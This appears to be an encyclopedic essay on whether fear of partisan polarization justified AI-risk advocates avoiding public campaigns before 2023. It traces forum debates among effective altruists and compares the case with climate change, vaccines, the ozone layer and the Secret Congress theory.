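# Fear of partisan polarization as a reason to keep AI risk out of public debate

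## What was feared, and who said so before 2023

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. It is distinct from harms such as biased hiring software or job losses from automation. In the 2010s only a small community worried about it: some researchers at universities and AI companies, a few nonprofit institutes, mostly around Oxford and San Francisco, and some donors. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. They debated on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

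Most of them raised AI risk with researchers, funders and officials, and avoided campaigns aimed at the general public. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which persuaded many of them, also sold well to general readers, but hardly anyone tried to organize those readers politically. Fear of polarization was only one of several reasons. They also worried that their message would come out garbled, that governments would act too early and badly, and that hostility would alienate the community's friends inside the AI companies.

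The fear was mostly about the United States. It drew on the example of climate change, a technical problem that Americans had come to see as a partisan issue.

### The fear in four steps

Four terms from the study of public opinion help to state the fear. To illustrate all four, suppose a town is considering a bypass.

Salience is how much attention voters and politicians give an issue compared with other issues. A proposed bypass, for example, has almost no salience while it is only a line in a planning document. Its salience rises once construction closes the main road for a month, and people start complaining and every candidate for mayor has to respond.

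A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders or media about which position its supporters should take. For example, a resident who has never looked at the plans for a bypass starts opposing it after the mayor, a member of her party, says on local radio that it is a waste of money.

Partisan sorting is the process by which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. Suppose half of a town's Democrats and half of its Republicans support a proposed bypass, and two years later 10% of the Democrats and 90% of the Republicans do. If the parties are the same size, overall support is still 50%, but a person's party now predicts their opinion.

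Polarization is a wide gap between the parties' positions on an issue. Sorting widened the gap among the town's voters from zero to 80 points. A gap can also open among politicians alone, when the two groups on the council vote as blocs while the residents are still mixed.

With these terms the fear becomes a chain:

1. AI risk gains salience with the general public.
2. The two parties take opposite sides on it.
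3. Voters follow their party's cues, and opinion sorts.
4. Each party blocks the other's bills, and laws on AI risk fail.

Any of these steps could fail even if the one before it holds. An issue can be prominent without dividing people along party lines. Leaders can fight over something their voters ignore. A party with enough votes can sometimes pass a law over the other's objections. People who voiced the fear before 2023 usually stated one or two of the steps and left readers to infer the rest.

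### A quarrel about a candidate

In an early discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the autumn of 2019, a user asked under the title *X-risk dollars → Andrew Yang?* whether donors concerned with existential risk ("x-risk", a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) should back Andrew Yang. Yang, an entrepreneur, was running for the Democratic presidential nomination, mainly on the issue of jobs lost to automation. The user believed that Yang understood AI risk, and thought a presidential primary was surprisingly cheap to influence because Tom Steyer, another outsider, had spent $7 million on advertisements in early states to great effect.

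A commenter whom another participant calls Ben disagreed. Ben wrote that nobody yet had a policy for a president to carry out, and that the plan was most likely to do serious harm by tying AI safety to an existing political fight, so that people came to see it as another debate between Republicans and Democrats. Ben thought Yang made this worse, because Yang's signature claim was that automation was already a major problem for jobs. Ben doubted that claim and thought it would be terrible if the public came to associate AI risk mainly with it.

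Another participant went much further and preferred that people in government not think about powerful AI at all until the decisive period was near. They gave three reasons. Governments could do little that was useful, so whatever they did would probably do harm. The issue would become tribal, as climate change had. And if a president made the subject fashionable, a hundred or a thousand times as many people would rush into a young field with no settled standards, the kind of rush they believed had ruined nanotechnology. They said the first reason was decisive, and they might well have accepted the other risks, including politicization, if there had been concrete, helpful policies for governments to adopt.

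One commenter disagreed with the fourth step of the chain, pointing out that plenty of major policy has come from partisan effort. The commenter argued that a faction that adopts a cause brings it support, and can pass laws when in the majority and use other tools when in the minority. Philanthropy continues either way, as it has on abortion and the environment. A bipartisan idea, the commenter wrote, is "more agreeable, but also more likely to be ignored." Yang also wanted a second person to authorize any nuclear strike, and the commenter asked whether anyone would refuse to support that for fear of making it partisan. The commenter suspected that people disliked political drama in their own surroundings and had mistaken that dislike for strategy.

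The dissenter also doubted that the parties would split, since they had not split over automation, Yang's most prominent theme. Someone replied that automation had become pretty polarized, but the participants meant different things by the word. The dissenter asked whether "polarized" merely meant that camps could no longer reason with each other, which in the dissenter's view had already happened with AI risk. The person who had first raised the danger meant Democrats and Republicans adopting opposed party lines, and granted that this was not happening.

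### Reflex or coalition

A few months later the worry came up on LessWrong, this time with some theory behind it. The setting was an older post, *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy*. It probably dates from 2018, since it refers to Lilliana Mason's *Uncivil Agreement*, a study of partisan identity published that year, as a recent book. The author appears to be Ikaxas, whose *Ikaxas' Shortform Feed* also argues for treating global coordination as a cause in its own right.

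Ikaxas said they knew almost nothing about the subject and had spent about an hour thinking about the post and two hours writing it. In a short passage on politics, Ikaxas wrote that AI safety must not divide the parties the way climate change had, adding that this might be obvious but that Ikaxas had not seen anyone say it. Neither party was talking about AI safety then, though Democrats seemed to talk more about technology in general.

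It was harder to say how to prevent a partisan division. Anyone who thinks the public should not hear much about AI safety can avoid raising it in public. Ikaxas remembered other people giving a different reason to do so, which was that a lay audience would almost certainly receive a distorted message. But worldwide coordination on AI would probably need politicians, and politicians who want to keep their seats attend to what voters care about. So somebody might have to make voters care, and most issues that voters care about seemed to Ikaxas to be polarized. Ikaxas could think of only one exception, social media, which was prominent in national debate but not especially partisan. Ikaxas thought Mason's book might refute the general claim, but admitted not having read it.

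The reply came in February 2020. Yang had just left the race, on the 11th, and *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy* was linked from elsewhere on the forum on the 16th. The person replying was almost certainly Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor. The comments recommend Dai's list of philosophical problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), and Dai has argued elsewhere that more philosophers should work on such problems.

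Dai considered the politics of AI risk very important but could find almost no discussion of it. This seemed to be the only post about it on either forum. Ikaxas found the lack of discussion worrying, if true, but warned that the search function was unreliable. The lack of posts is odd for a community that wrote long essays on nearly everything, but the quarrel over Yang shows that people had discussed the subject in comments under a question about campaign donations.

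The two then disagreed about why parties divide. Dai thought polarization was inevitable unless AI advanced extremely fast or safety turned out to be easy. Otherwise, Dai argued, safety researchers would need time, and someone would have to stop or slow AI development to give it to them. This would hurt the companies, people who benefited from existing systems, and people who were hopeful about technology generally. They would resist politically, and the issue would polarize as climate change had.

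Ikaxas had pictured a simpler, almost automatic process. Parties tend to take opposite stances, so if one starts to talk about AI safety, the other will come out against it, and voters will adopt their party's stance. Ikaxas did not see why the clash of interests that Dai described should follow party lines. Perhaps the content of an issue decides which side picks it up. According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral instincts, a cause that appeals to care for others suits the left, while defending big business fits Republicans better. The AI companies were also not behaving like oil companies, since DeepMind, OpenAI and, to some degree, Facebook had publicly accepted many of the concerns.

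Ikaxas's example of the reflex was also Yang. If Yang had won the nomination, Donald Trump might have opposed his position on AI simply because it was Yang's, and Trump's supporters would have become sceptical of AI risk. With Yang out of the race, this seemed less likely, though it could still happen with someone else.

Dai accepted the reflex but thought "a more fundamental dynamics" lay behind it. Parties are coalitions whose member groups support each other's interests, and joining an existing coalition is much easier than building one. Once the advocates of a cause have joined one party, their opponents have a strong reason to join the other. Dai also offered a second reading of the friendly AI companies, in which they had co-opted the more optimistic of the people concerned about AI risk and intimidated the pessimists into silence. In this reading, the pessimists knew they would lose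 an open conflict, so they were waiting for opportunities and working partly on a stronger case to put to the public. Dai thought the truth probably lay between the two readings. Ikaxas had assumed that nobody talked of slowing AI because the idea was so unrealistic, and was surprised that people might feel pressure to keep quiet.

Whether keeping a low profile could prevent division depends on which of them was right. If division is a reflex, one careless candidate can set it off, and patience or approaching both parties at once might avoid it. If it comes from coalitions, a demand that costs somebody money sets it off, and a low profile can delay the conflict only as long as it delays the demand. Dai's account is the more developed of the two, and it gives no reason to believe that keeping quiet would have prevented division. It attributes the pessimists' silence to weakness.

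Neither of them had studied the climate case on which the comparison rested. Ikaxas said so, and suggested that someone look into the case soon.

### The warning against a culture war

On 21 June 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* on LessWrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. The post was about the reluctance of people in machine learning (ML), the field that builds today's AI systems, to discuss where their work was heading.

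One reader said that when people raised AGI safety over lunch in a machine-learning group, colleagues found it distracting, and rude because it implied that their own work did harm. It also lowered the speaker's standing by marking them as a LessWrong type and therefore, presumably, as "anti-woke". In at least one workplace, then, the subject had taken on a political association while most voters had never heard of it. If that experience was at all common, AI risk does not strictly need to reach the public before something like polarization sets in.

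Another participant noticed that the machine-learning field had accepted responsibility for fairness, the effort to keep AI from treating groups of people unequally, and wanted it to do the same for alignment. They thought the typical researcher relies more on tribal feeling than on systematic thought to decide which moral issues matter. They hinted that this could be used but declined to say how.

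Someone took the hint to mean merging alignment with left-wing causes so that politicians outside the right would regulate AGI, and immediately objected. The objector argued that a culture war over AI could end in a victory that brings regulation, a victory that brings hostility to regulation, or defeat. On a quick reading of American politics, and without giving figures, the objector judged the first outcome, the good one, less likely than the other two combined. This was because the Electoral College and gerrymandered districts favour one side in many such fights, and because culture-war issues make little progress in Congress. For the last point, the objector linked to an article on Secret Congress, the theory that US lawmakers pass more cross-party laws on issues that attract little public attention.

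This is the closest anyone came before 2023 to writing out the full chain, and its author soon withdrew it, at least as an answer to that conversation. The other participant had been thinking about how to get machine-learning researchers, rather than Congress, to take responsibility for the problem, and agreed that a culture war was an unreliable route to legislation. They asked whether tripling the number of capable researchers who cared about alignment would help if all the newcomers leaned left in the quarrel between protecting marginalized groups and protecting norms of open discussion. Another commenter thought an alliance with diversity activism would completely absorb AI safety, and cited the risks section that OpenAI had written for its image generator DALL·E 2, much of which was about stereotypes.

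### Policy, assumption or afterthought

Any deliberate policy of keeping a low profile to avoid polarization would most likely have appeared in the documents of those who funded work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was one of the main funders, described its approach in late 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Its money had gone largely to universities, research institutes and think tanks, which is consistent with a low profile, but the foundation attributed its caution to "sign uncertainty", the difficulty of knowing whether reaching a given goal would help or harm.

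In Open Philanthropy's example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If the chances are instead 40% for the same benefit, 20% for 100 units of harm and 40% for nothing, the expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, and each unit of benefit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. To illustrate the risk of harm, Open Philanthropy asked, among other things, whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. It did not mention polarization, though a public campaign that might turn one party against AI safety would have been a natural illustration.

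Other writing from the period gives other reasons. In a discussion of Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, from about 2017, a reader pointed to a wide consensus that acting prematurely is dangerous, because ill-conceived early moves can shape everything after them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, did use the climate comparison in an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried that August. He imagined oil executives and environmentalists as members of one happy "fossil fuel community", and asked whether AI safety people should be as friendly as they were with the companies building AI. His comparison was about relations with an industry, not between Democrats and Republicans. That December, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace summarized Alexander's reasons against slowing AI, starting with the danger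 of losing an arms race to less careful developers abroad.

People voiced this fear in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022, so it was not invented after 2023 to excuse the earlier silence. Some of them mentioned climate change without elaborating, which suggests they expected readers to share their assumption. But the evidence comes from a handful of forum users, most of them pseudonymous. One called the passage a first attempt, and another retracted the point. This evidence does not support the stronger claim that organizations kept quiet to avoid partisan polarization.

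Written evidence probably understates how common the worry was, since people who avoid public discussion leave few written records. The participant who would not explain their idea in 2022 said that careless talk about it on LessWrong would look bad to outsiders, and that they were mostly thinking it over elsewhere.

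## How an issue comes to divide the parties

In 2020 Ikaxas suggested that someone study how climate change had become partisan. Social scientists had by then been studying the question for more than twenty years. They had good data, because Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 how much they worry about global warming.

Climate change is a poor example of attention alone dividing the public. Americans heard about global warming for about a decade before their views split along party lines. By then, there was also a treaty to argue about, a president campaigning for it and an organized opposition.

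### Climate opinion from 1988 to 2026

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988, when it moved from scientific journals and congressional hearings into the news. In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990, Democrats, independents and Republicans worried almost equally about global warming, and about five other environmental problems such as air pollution and the loss of tropical rainforests. Guber added up each person's answers on all six problems to make a scale of worry from 0 to 18. With age, education, income, race and gender held constant, a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican in 1990, 2.1 points higher in 2000 and 4.5 points higher in 2010.

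Members of Congress had been splitting along party lines on environmental votes since at least the early 1970s, though only mildly at first. For about twenty years, their voters did not split the same way.

The first sign that Americans were dividing by party over global warming came in the autumn of 1997. President Bill Clinton's administration was campaigning for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that would commit rich countries to cutting greenhouse gases, and opened the public debate with a White House conference on 6 October. Hundreds of news stories followed within two months, according to Krosnick and Visser (1998), in *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming*, and business and advocacy groups paid for advertisements. The political psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues commissioned interviews with 688 adults in the five weeks before the conference, and surveyed the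 country again after the campaign. Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook (1998), in *American Opinion on Global Warming*, reported that most Americans in both surveys believed global warming was real, bad for people and worth combating, but that opinion had become "more politicized" even though these totals held steady.

These two surveys are the closest anyone has come to testing the fear directly, and they partly support it. A burst of coverage left overall opinion unchanged but divided it more along party lines. During that coverage, however, a Democratic president was asking for a specific and expensive treaty, and companies were paying for advertisements about it. The surveys cannot separate the effect of attention from the effect of who was speaking and what he wanted.

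Gallup's later polls show how the gap grew. The table's figures up to 2010 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), those for 2017 from *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming* (Norman, 2017), and those for 2026 from *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (Gallup, 2026).

| Year | Worry a great deal, % (Dem. / Rep.) | Gap | Say effects have already begun, % (Dem. / Rep.) | Gap | Around that time |
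|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | not asked | | 52 / 48 | 4 | Campaign for the Kyoto Protocol |
| 2001 | 45 / 23 | 22 | 61 / 49 | 12 | President George W. Bush rejects Kyoto |
| 2004 | 35 / 15 | 20 | 57 / 42 | 15 | Two years before Al Gore's film |
| 2007 | 58 / 24 | 34 | 70 / 46 | 24 | The film wins an Academy Award |
| 2008 | 50 / 21 | 29 | 76 / 42 | 34 | Months before Barack Obama's election |
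| 2010 | 45 / 11 | 34 | 70 / 29 | 41 | A bill to cap emissions dies in the Senate |
| 2017 | 66 / 18 | 48 | 73 / 41 | 32 | Donald Trump takes office |
| 2026 | Rep. only: 6 | | 82 / 28 | 54 | Trump reverses earlier climate policy |

Small changes in the table mean little, because the margin of error for one party's supporters is about seven points and the reports do not seem to group respondents the same way (for 2016, Norman puts the share of Democrats who worried a great deal at 57%, and Dunlap and colleagues at 53%). The long-term trend is far larger. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed warming mainly on human activity, and by 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%. In another poll, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans say the federal government does too little about climate change.

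People who blame publicity for the division usually blame Al Gore, Clinton's vice president and the Democratic nominee in 2000, whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. The timing only weakly supports the idea, which Guber herself found tempting, that activists like Gore emboldened their opponents. The gap widened in the years around the film mostly because Democrats became more worried. Worry among Democrats rose from 35% in 2004 to 58% in 2007, while worry among Republicans also rose, from 15% to 24%. The share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming was 59% in 2004, 50% in 2005, and 59% again in 2008.

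The Republican retreat came later, between March 2008 and March 2010, when the share of Republicans who said that warming had begun fell from 42% to 29% and the share who worried a great deal fell by half. In that time the economy collapsed, which reduced worry among Democrats too, and Obama took office with majorities in both houses of Congress and a plan to limit emissions. John McCain, the Republican candidate he defeated, had also supported limits. In *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows*, Dunlap (2008) had wondered whether McCain's position would persuade ordinary Republicans, but any such effect was gone within months of the election.

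### Following leaders and recoiling from opponents

The standard account of party cues is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which Guber applies to climate. In Zaller's model, people's opinions depend on which political messages they receive and accept, and they mostly accept messages from leaders whose outlook they share. Voters who follow the news closely move toward the shared view when the leaders of both parties agree, but they split furthest when the leaders split, because they have heard the most cues.

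Climate opinion since 2000 fits the model well. Dunlap and colleagues compared people with and without college degrees on whether they thought the effects of warming had begun. From 2001 to 2008 the parties were 15 points apart among people without a degree and 30 points apart among graduates. From 2009 to 2016 the gaps were 29 and 45 points. Guber found a similar pattern in 2010. Democrats who said they understood the issue well worried more than other Democrats, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. Partisanship may explain some of the claimed understanding, since committed partisans may be quicker to say they understand a subject. And in the 1997 surveys, Krosnick's team had found the strongest effect among people who knew little about global warming. People with little other information may rely on their party when a controversy is new, and the well informed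 may become more divided than they are as party cues accumulate, but nobody has shown this.

Many American conservatives doubt the scientific consensus on evolution as well as on climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives consumed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Their doubts about climate change therefore seem to come from political leaders and commentators, and not simply from a general distrust of science.

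Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that much of Republicans' climate scepticism was a reaction against Democrats rather than something they learned from other Republicans. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They then used software to measure the party cues in news coverage over the same years. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with the cues from politicians, especially Democratic politicians. To get better evidence of cause and effect, they also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

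Ikaxas feared something close to this from an Andrew Yang nomination. But if Merkley and Stecula are right, Republicans could have turned against the idea on hearing it from Yang, even if Trump had said nothing. The polling part of their study has an obvious weakness. Democrats talk about climate most when they are promoting a treaty or a bill, so some of the apparent reaction to the speaker may be a reaction to the proposal.

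### Who pays for opposition, and who joins it

Cues explain how voters learn their party's position, but not how the party came to have it. Democrats could in principle have defended coal miners' jobs while Republicans pushed to protect nature.

Dunlap and colleagues attribute the partisan divide over climate change mainly to money. Cutting greenhouse gases threatened the income of fossil fuel companies. These companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and wealthy conservative donors supported what Dunlap and colleagues call a "denial countermovement" of think tanks, front groups, bloggers and dissenting scientists, which supplied reasons to doubt the science. *Global Warming and Expressed Belief* (Moynihan, Langer and Craighill, 2010) summarizes earlier work by McCright and Dunlap, according to which conservative think tanks had already, around the time of Kyoto, effectively challenged the idea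 that warming was a serious problem. Radio hosts such as Rush Limbaugh repeated the doubts. In an essay for Gallup, Dunlap judged that this campaign had helped make Republican leaders sceptical, and that their voters then followed.

After Obama's election, donors also put direct pressure on politicians. A network led by the brothers Charles and David Koch, whose fortune came partly from oil refining, funded groups such as Americans for Prosperity, which backed Republican candidates and pushed them toward very conservative positions. In 2009 these groups turned the anger of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began that year, against the climate bill.

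This account is persuasive as a history of who funded whom, but weaker as an estimate of how much the money changed voters' minds. The campaign against the bill, the recession and the arrival of a new Democratic president nearly coincided, so their effects are hard to separate. Dunlap and McCright have also spent much of their careers arguing that organized denial was the main cause.

Money also does not explain why people with no stake in oil joined in. Wei Dai's theory that parties are coalitions whose members support each other's causes helps here. The wider conservative movement objected to new regulation of almost any kind, and limits on emissions would have required a lot of it. Dunlap and colleagues describe activists turning climate into a test of loyalty alongside abortion, guns, immigration and taxes. By 2016 conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats were between 49 and 65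 points apart on Gallup's six questions about warming, compared with 33 to 47 points for all Republicans and all Democrats. Guber found that the parties had also drifted apart, though less, on rainforests and on soil contaminated by toxic waste, two subjects that hardly anyone was fighting about.

Such figures are consistent with a trade between coalition partners, but they do not prove that one took place. American voters were sorting by party on many issues in these years, and that broader trend would produce similar figures. Better evidence would show, for example, oil interests helping religious conservatives with their legislation and getting votes on climate in return.

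### The two vaccines

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge risks, argues that a person's opinion about climate change has no measurable effect on the climate but may lose them friends. So once an opinion marks membership in a group, people have good reason to interpret the evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing, and those who reason best will be best at doing this. Kahan calls the process cultural cognition.

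His best-known example is the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which spreads through sex and is the main cause of cervical cancer. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested how people of different outlooks judged the vaccine in *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why*. People who valued traditional gender roles and family autonomy tended to think its risks outweighed its benefits, and people with more egalitarian and collective values tended to think the opposite. Balanced information moved the two groups further apart. The researchers also attributed the arguments to invented experts whose looks and publications suggested a particular outlook. Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the Communications Failures*, reports that the division deepened when a traditional-seeming expert criticized the vaccine and an egalitarian-seeming one defended it, and disappeared when the experts swapped arguments.

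The division was not inevitable outside the laboratory either. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) compares HPV with hepatitis B, which also spreads through sex and causes liver cancer. A few years before the HPV dispute, states across the country had added the hepatitis B vaccine to those children need for school, and hardly anyone objected. When dozens of state legislatures took up similar proposals for the HPV vaccine after 2006, all but one rejected them. During the HPV dispute, more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine.

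Kahan and Landrum trace the difference to choices by Merck, the manufacturer. Merck asked for fast-track approval, and because the strongest case for speed was cervical cancer, regulators at first approved the vaccine only for girls and women. This gave newspapers and magazines a story about a sex-related shot for schoolgirls. Normally, public-health boards, which legislatures rarely interfere with, update the lists of vaccines required for school, and parents hear about a new vaccine from their own doctor. Religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose approval if nobody made the vaccine mandatory. But Merck then paid for a national campaign to make it compulsory, working through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also gave money to Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered vaccination for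 schoolgirls. Reporters found the contributions, and the Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone had received a shot under it.

This comparison is the strongest evidence here for keeping a low profile. Kahan and Landrum infer that the hepatitis B vaccine succeeded partly because the public barely noticed it, though the two cases they compare also differ in other ways. A low profile could also work for the vaccine because health boards already had the legal power to require it. Before 2023, no American agency had a comparable power over advanced AI. Congress would probably have had to pass a law to create that power, and someone would have had to campaign for it in public.

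### What silence could prevent

The fear of polarization was justified in one respect, since voters cannot divide along party lines over an issue they have never heard of. If nobody had ever spoken to the general public about global warming, party cues would have reached few voters, and people could hardly have used the issue to show which side they were on. The widening partisan gap among college graduates also suggests that exposure matters.

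The companies, however, would still have known about the treaty without a public debate. A firm that stands to lose money from a bill will hire lobbyists whether or not the bill is in the news, and its allies in Congress do not need polls to decide how to vote. In July 1997, before the autumn campaign began, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Ordinary Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on the subject then, and senators of both parties objected to the cost and the terms.

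A low profile can therefore keep voters from sorting by party for a while, but it does little to stop the politicians who pass or block laws from dividing over a costly proposal, as they did over environmental bills from the 1970s on.

Attention is also the part that advocates control least. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that what members said about climate followed news stories and outside events, "both for better and for worse." Advocates have more control over the choices that Merck got wrong. They can decide who speaks first, which groups they pay or join, whether they ask for a mandate, and whether they go to a legislature or a regulator. Staying quiet doesn't help them make those choices well. Advocates who avoid the public for ten years get no practice at addressing it and leave others free to speak first.

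These choices are not entirely free, though. If the only measures that would reduce a danger are expensive, they will still be expensive when a friendlier messenger proposes them. Dai made this point about slowing AI development. In Kahan's experiment, swapping the experts made the division over a vaccine disappear, but the participants stood to lose nothing if the other side won. An oil company stood to lose money under Kyoto and would have fought it no matter who presented it.

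### The ozone layer, and climate abroad

An issue can get heavy public attention without dividing the parties, as the ozone layer did in the 1980s. In 1985 British scientists reported that it was thinning badly over Antarctica every spring. The cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Newspapers and television covered the "ozone hole" heavily, and the danger of skin cancer was easy to grasp. Ronald Reagan, a Republican president who disliked regulation, signed the Montreal Protocol limiting CFCs in 1987, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 the following March.

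The four mechanisms explain this fairly well. The leaders of both parties sent the same cue. A handful of companies made the chemicals, and DuPont, the largest, was developing substitutes to sell instead. DuPont had resisted regulation for years, but in the same month as the Senate vote it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Households noticed little except a different propellant in their hairspray. A few House Republicans tried and failed to repeal the American phase-out in 1995, but no coalition formed to defend the old chemicals, and ozone never became a marker of party identity.

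As with ozone, Americans have heard alarming things about power lines, artificial sweeteners and food colouring without dividing over them by party. Anyone who wants to know how often issues become partisan will overestimate it by studying only those that did.

In *Long-Run Trends in Partisan Polarization of Climate Policy-Relevant Attitudes Across Countries*, Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan used surveys from 36 countries between 1993 and 2020 that asked how dangerous people thought climate change was. For each country and year, they calculated how much of the variation in answers could be predicted from the party a person supported, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The score stayed low and fairly flat in 22 countries and clearly rose in the other 14, most steeply in the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

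Japan is one of the 22, although it hosted the Kyoto conference and its public almost certainly heard about climate change. But Caldwell and colleagues did not measure how much attention the issue received in each country. In some countries, especially in Eastern Europe, scores may have stayed low because voters heard less about it or because party loyalties are generally weaker.

In their ranking, four of the six countries where polarization grew fastest are large producers of fossil fuels: the United States, Australia, Norway and Canada. The other two, New Zealand and Finland, are not, and Russia and Mexico produce a great deal of oil but show no such trend. So having an industry to protect may help make climate partisan, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

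Caldwell and colleagues also checked whether the party divide was a divide over economics. If free-market voters' dislike of regulation had driven it, people's climate views should have become tied to their views on private enterprise and inequality about as fast as to their party. This happened in the United States, and the pattern was similar in Canada and Spain. In most of the other countries where climate became partisan, the tie to party grew noticeably faster. These results support Dai's coalition theory for the country Dai wrote about, but suggest that it applies less well elsewhere.

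Party supporters in different regions also disagreed about different things. In the English-speaking countries, they came to disagree more about whether climate change was dangerous than about whether they would accept higher prices, higher taxes or a lower standard of living to protect the environment. In Western Europe, they disagreed more about accepting those sacrifices than about the danger. Persuading both parties that a risk is real may therefore be valuable, but it would not end their disagreement over who should pay to address it.

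### Where AI resembles climate

AI risk has several of the features that made climate change vulnerable to partisan division. Most people can't judge the technical arguments for themselves and have to trust somebody else's judgment, and the worst harm is in the future, so nobody can point to it yet. The most ambitious remedies would restrain a rich industry that has begun to spend heavily on elections. They would probably also need an international agreement, which invites the objection that turned the Senate against the Kyoto Protocol: America would restrict itself while its rivals went ahead.

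In other ways AI started from a better position than climate. Congress had been dividing over environmental bills for years before climate became a national issue, whereas neither party had a record on AI risk to defend. AI risk also had no advocate as prominent in one party as Al Gore, since Yang never came near the nomination. And the AI companies had been friendlier than the oil companies were, although Dai was wary of reading much into that.

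The costs would also fall differently. A limit on carbon raises the price of driving and heating for nearly everyone, and threatens the economies of regions that depend on coal or oil. A limit on the most advanced AI systems would fall first on a few companies, as the limit on CFCs did. But DuPont had another product to sell, while an AI company that has to stop building more powerful systems has no obvious substitute, and its investors put in their money expecting growth.

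Silence would be even less useful for AI than it would have been for climate, because people have many reasons to argue about AI that are unrelated to catastrophe, including jobs, children, copyright and the electricity that data centres use. Any of these could make AI as a whole a partisan issue. UPI (2026) reported that in Gallup's March 2026 poll, 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres, slightly more than the 44% who worried that much about climate change. A majority of Democrats were very worried about the data centres, compared with at most 38% of Republicans.

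## What a low profile was supposed to achieve

Since other disputes could make AI a partisan issue anyway, people worried about AI risk needed some reason to think that their own silence would help. Before 2023 hardly anyone spelled one out. They described what might go wrong if the public took notice, and the case for keeping quiet seemed to follow. It doesn't follow from that alone, because public attention may also do some good, and silence by itself gets nothing done. A complete argument would look something like this:

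1. If advocates campaign to the general public, the four-step chain from salience to failed laws will probably start sooner than it otherwise would.
2. While few voters have heard of AI risk, advocates can make progress with researchers, officials and lawmakers of both parties.
3. That progress is worth more than public pressure would achieve, given the risk of division.

Therefore, advocates should keep a low profile for now.

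Not everyone who favoured silence could have accepted all of this. In the 2019 quarrel over Andrew Yang, one participant thought there was nothing useful for governments to do about powerful AI, and so could not expect quiet progress with officials. Someone with that view could favour silence only to keep the parties from dividing over AI until there was a policy to ask for. The silence would have achieved nothing if the parties later divided anyway.

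### Secret Congress

The best-known support for working quietly is the theory of Secret Congress, which Simon Bazelon and the journalist Matthew Yglesias developed. *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*, a June 2021 essay in Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring, introduced the theory.

The case for a low profile starts with bills that Congress passed while few voters noticed, despite its reputation for deadlock. Near the end of Barack Obama's presidency, large majorities from both parties rewrote federal school policy, overhauled the Department of Veterans Affairs, authorized $305 billion for infrastructure and banned plastic microbeads from cosmetics. Under Donald Trump, Congress cracked down on money laundering through shell companies and put $35 billion into clean energy research. The famous bills of those years, on background checks for gun buyers, immigration and the repeal of Obama's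 health care law, all failed.

Bazelon and Yglesias think the lack of attention helped the obscure bills pass. A popular, well-known law makes the president look successful, and people increasingly vote for Congress based on their opinion of the president. A member of the other party who supports such a law therefore helps an opponent, and may face an angry challenger in the next primary. Supporting a law that voters have never heard of doesn't carry that risk.

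They advised advocates who can't outvote the other party to present their proposal as common sense, educate congressional staff and look for interested members on both sides. They thought hashtags and mass-membership groups would do more harm than good, and that the clean energy funding passed partly because nobody called it climate legislation. The one exception they allowed was that loud partisan campaigning can work if it leads to a landslide election victory.

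This advice suited effective altruists especially well. The essay mentions their habit of looking for neglected problems where progress is possible, and suggests that Congress has plenty of them. The 2022 warning against a culture war over AI linked to the essay.

A list of quiet successes is weak evidence, though, that avoiding publicity helps bills pass. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term and pass a few hundred, so most bills fail, and they also get little publicity. Bazelon and Yglesias did not compare the success rates of similar bills with and without publicity, which would be necessary to know whether obscurity helps.

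One of their main examples also ended up counting against the theory. When they wrote that President Joe Biden had signed a bill to repair water systems, only the Senate had passed it, by 89 votes to 2. It became law that November as part of a huge infrastructure package, which also passed with votes from both parties after months of news coverage.

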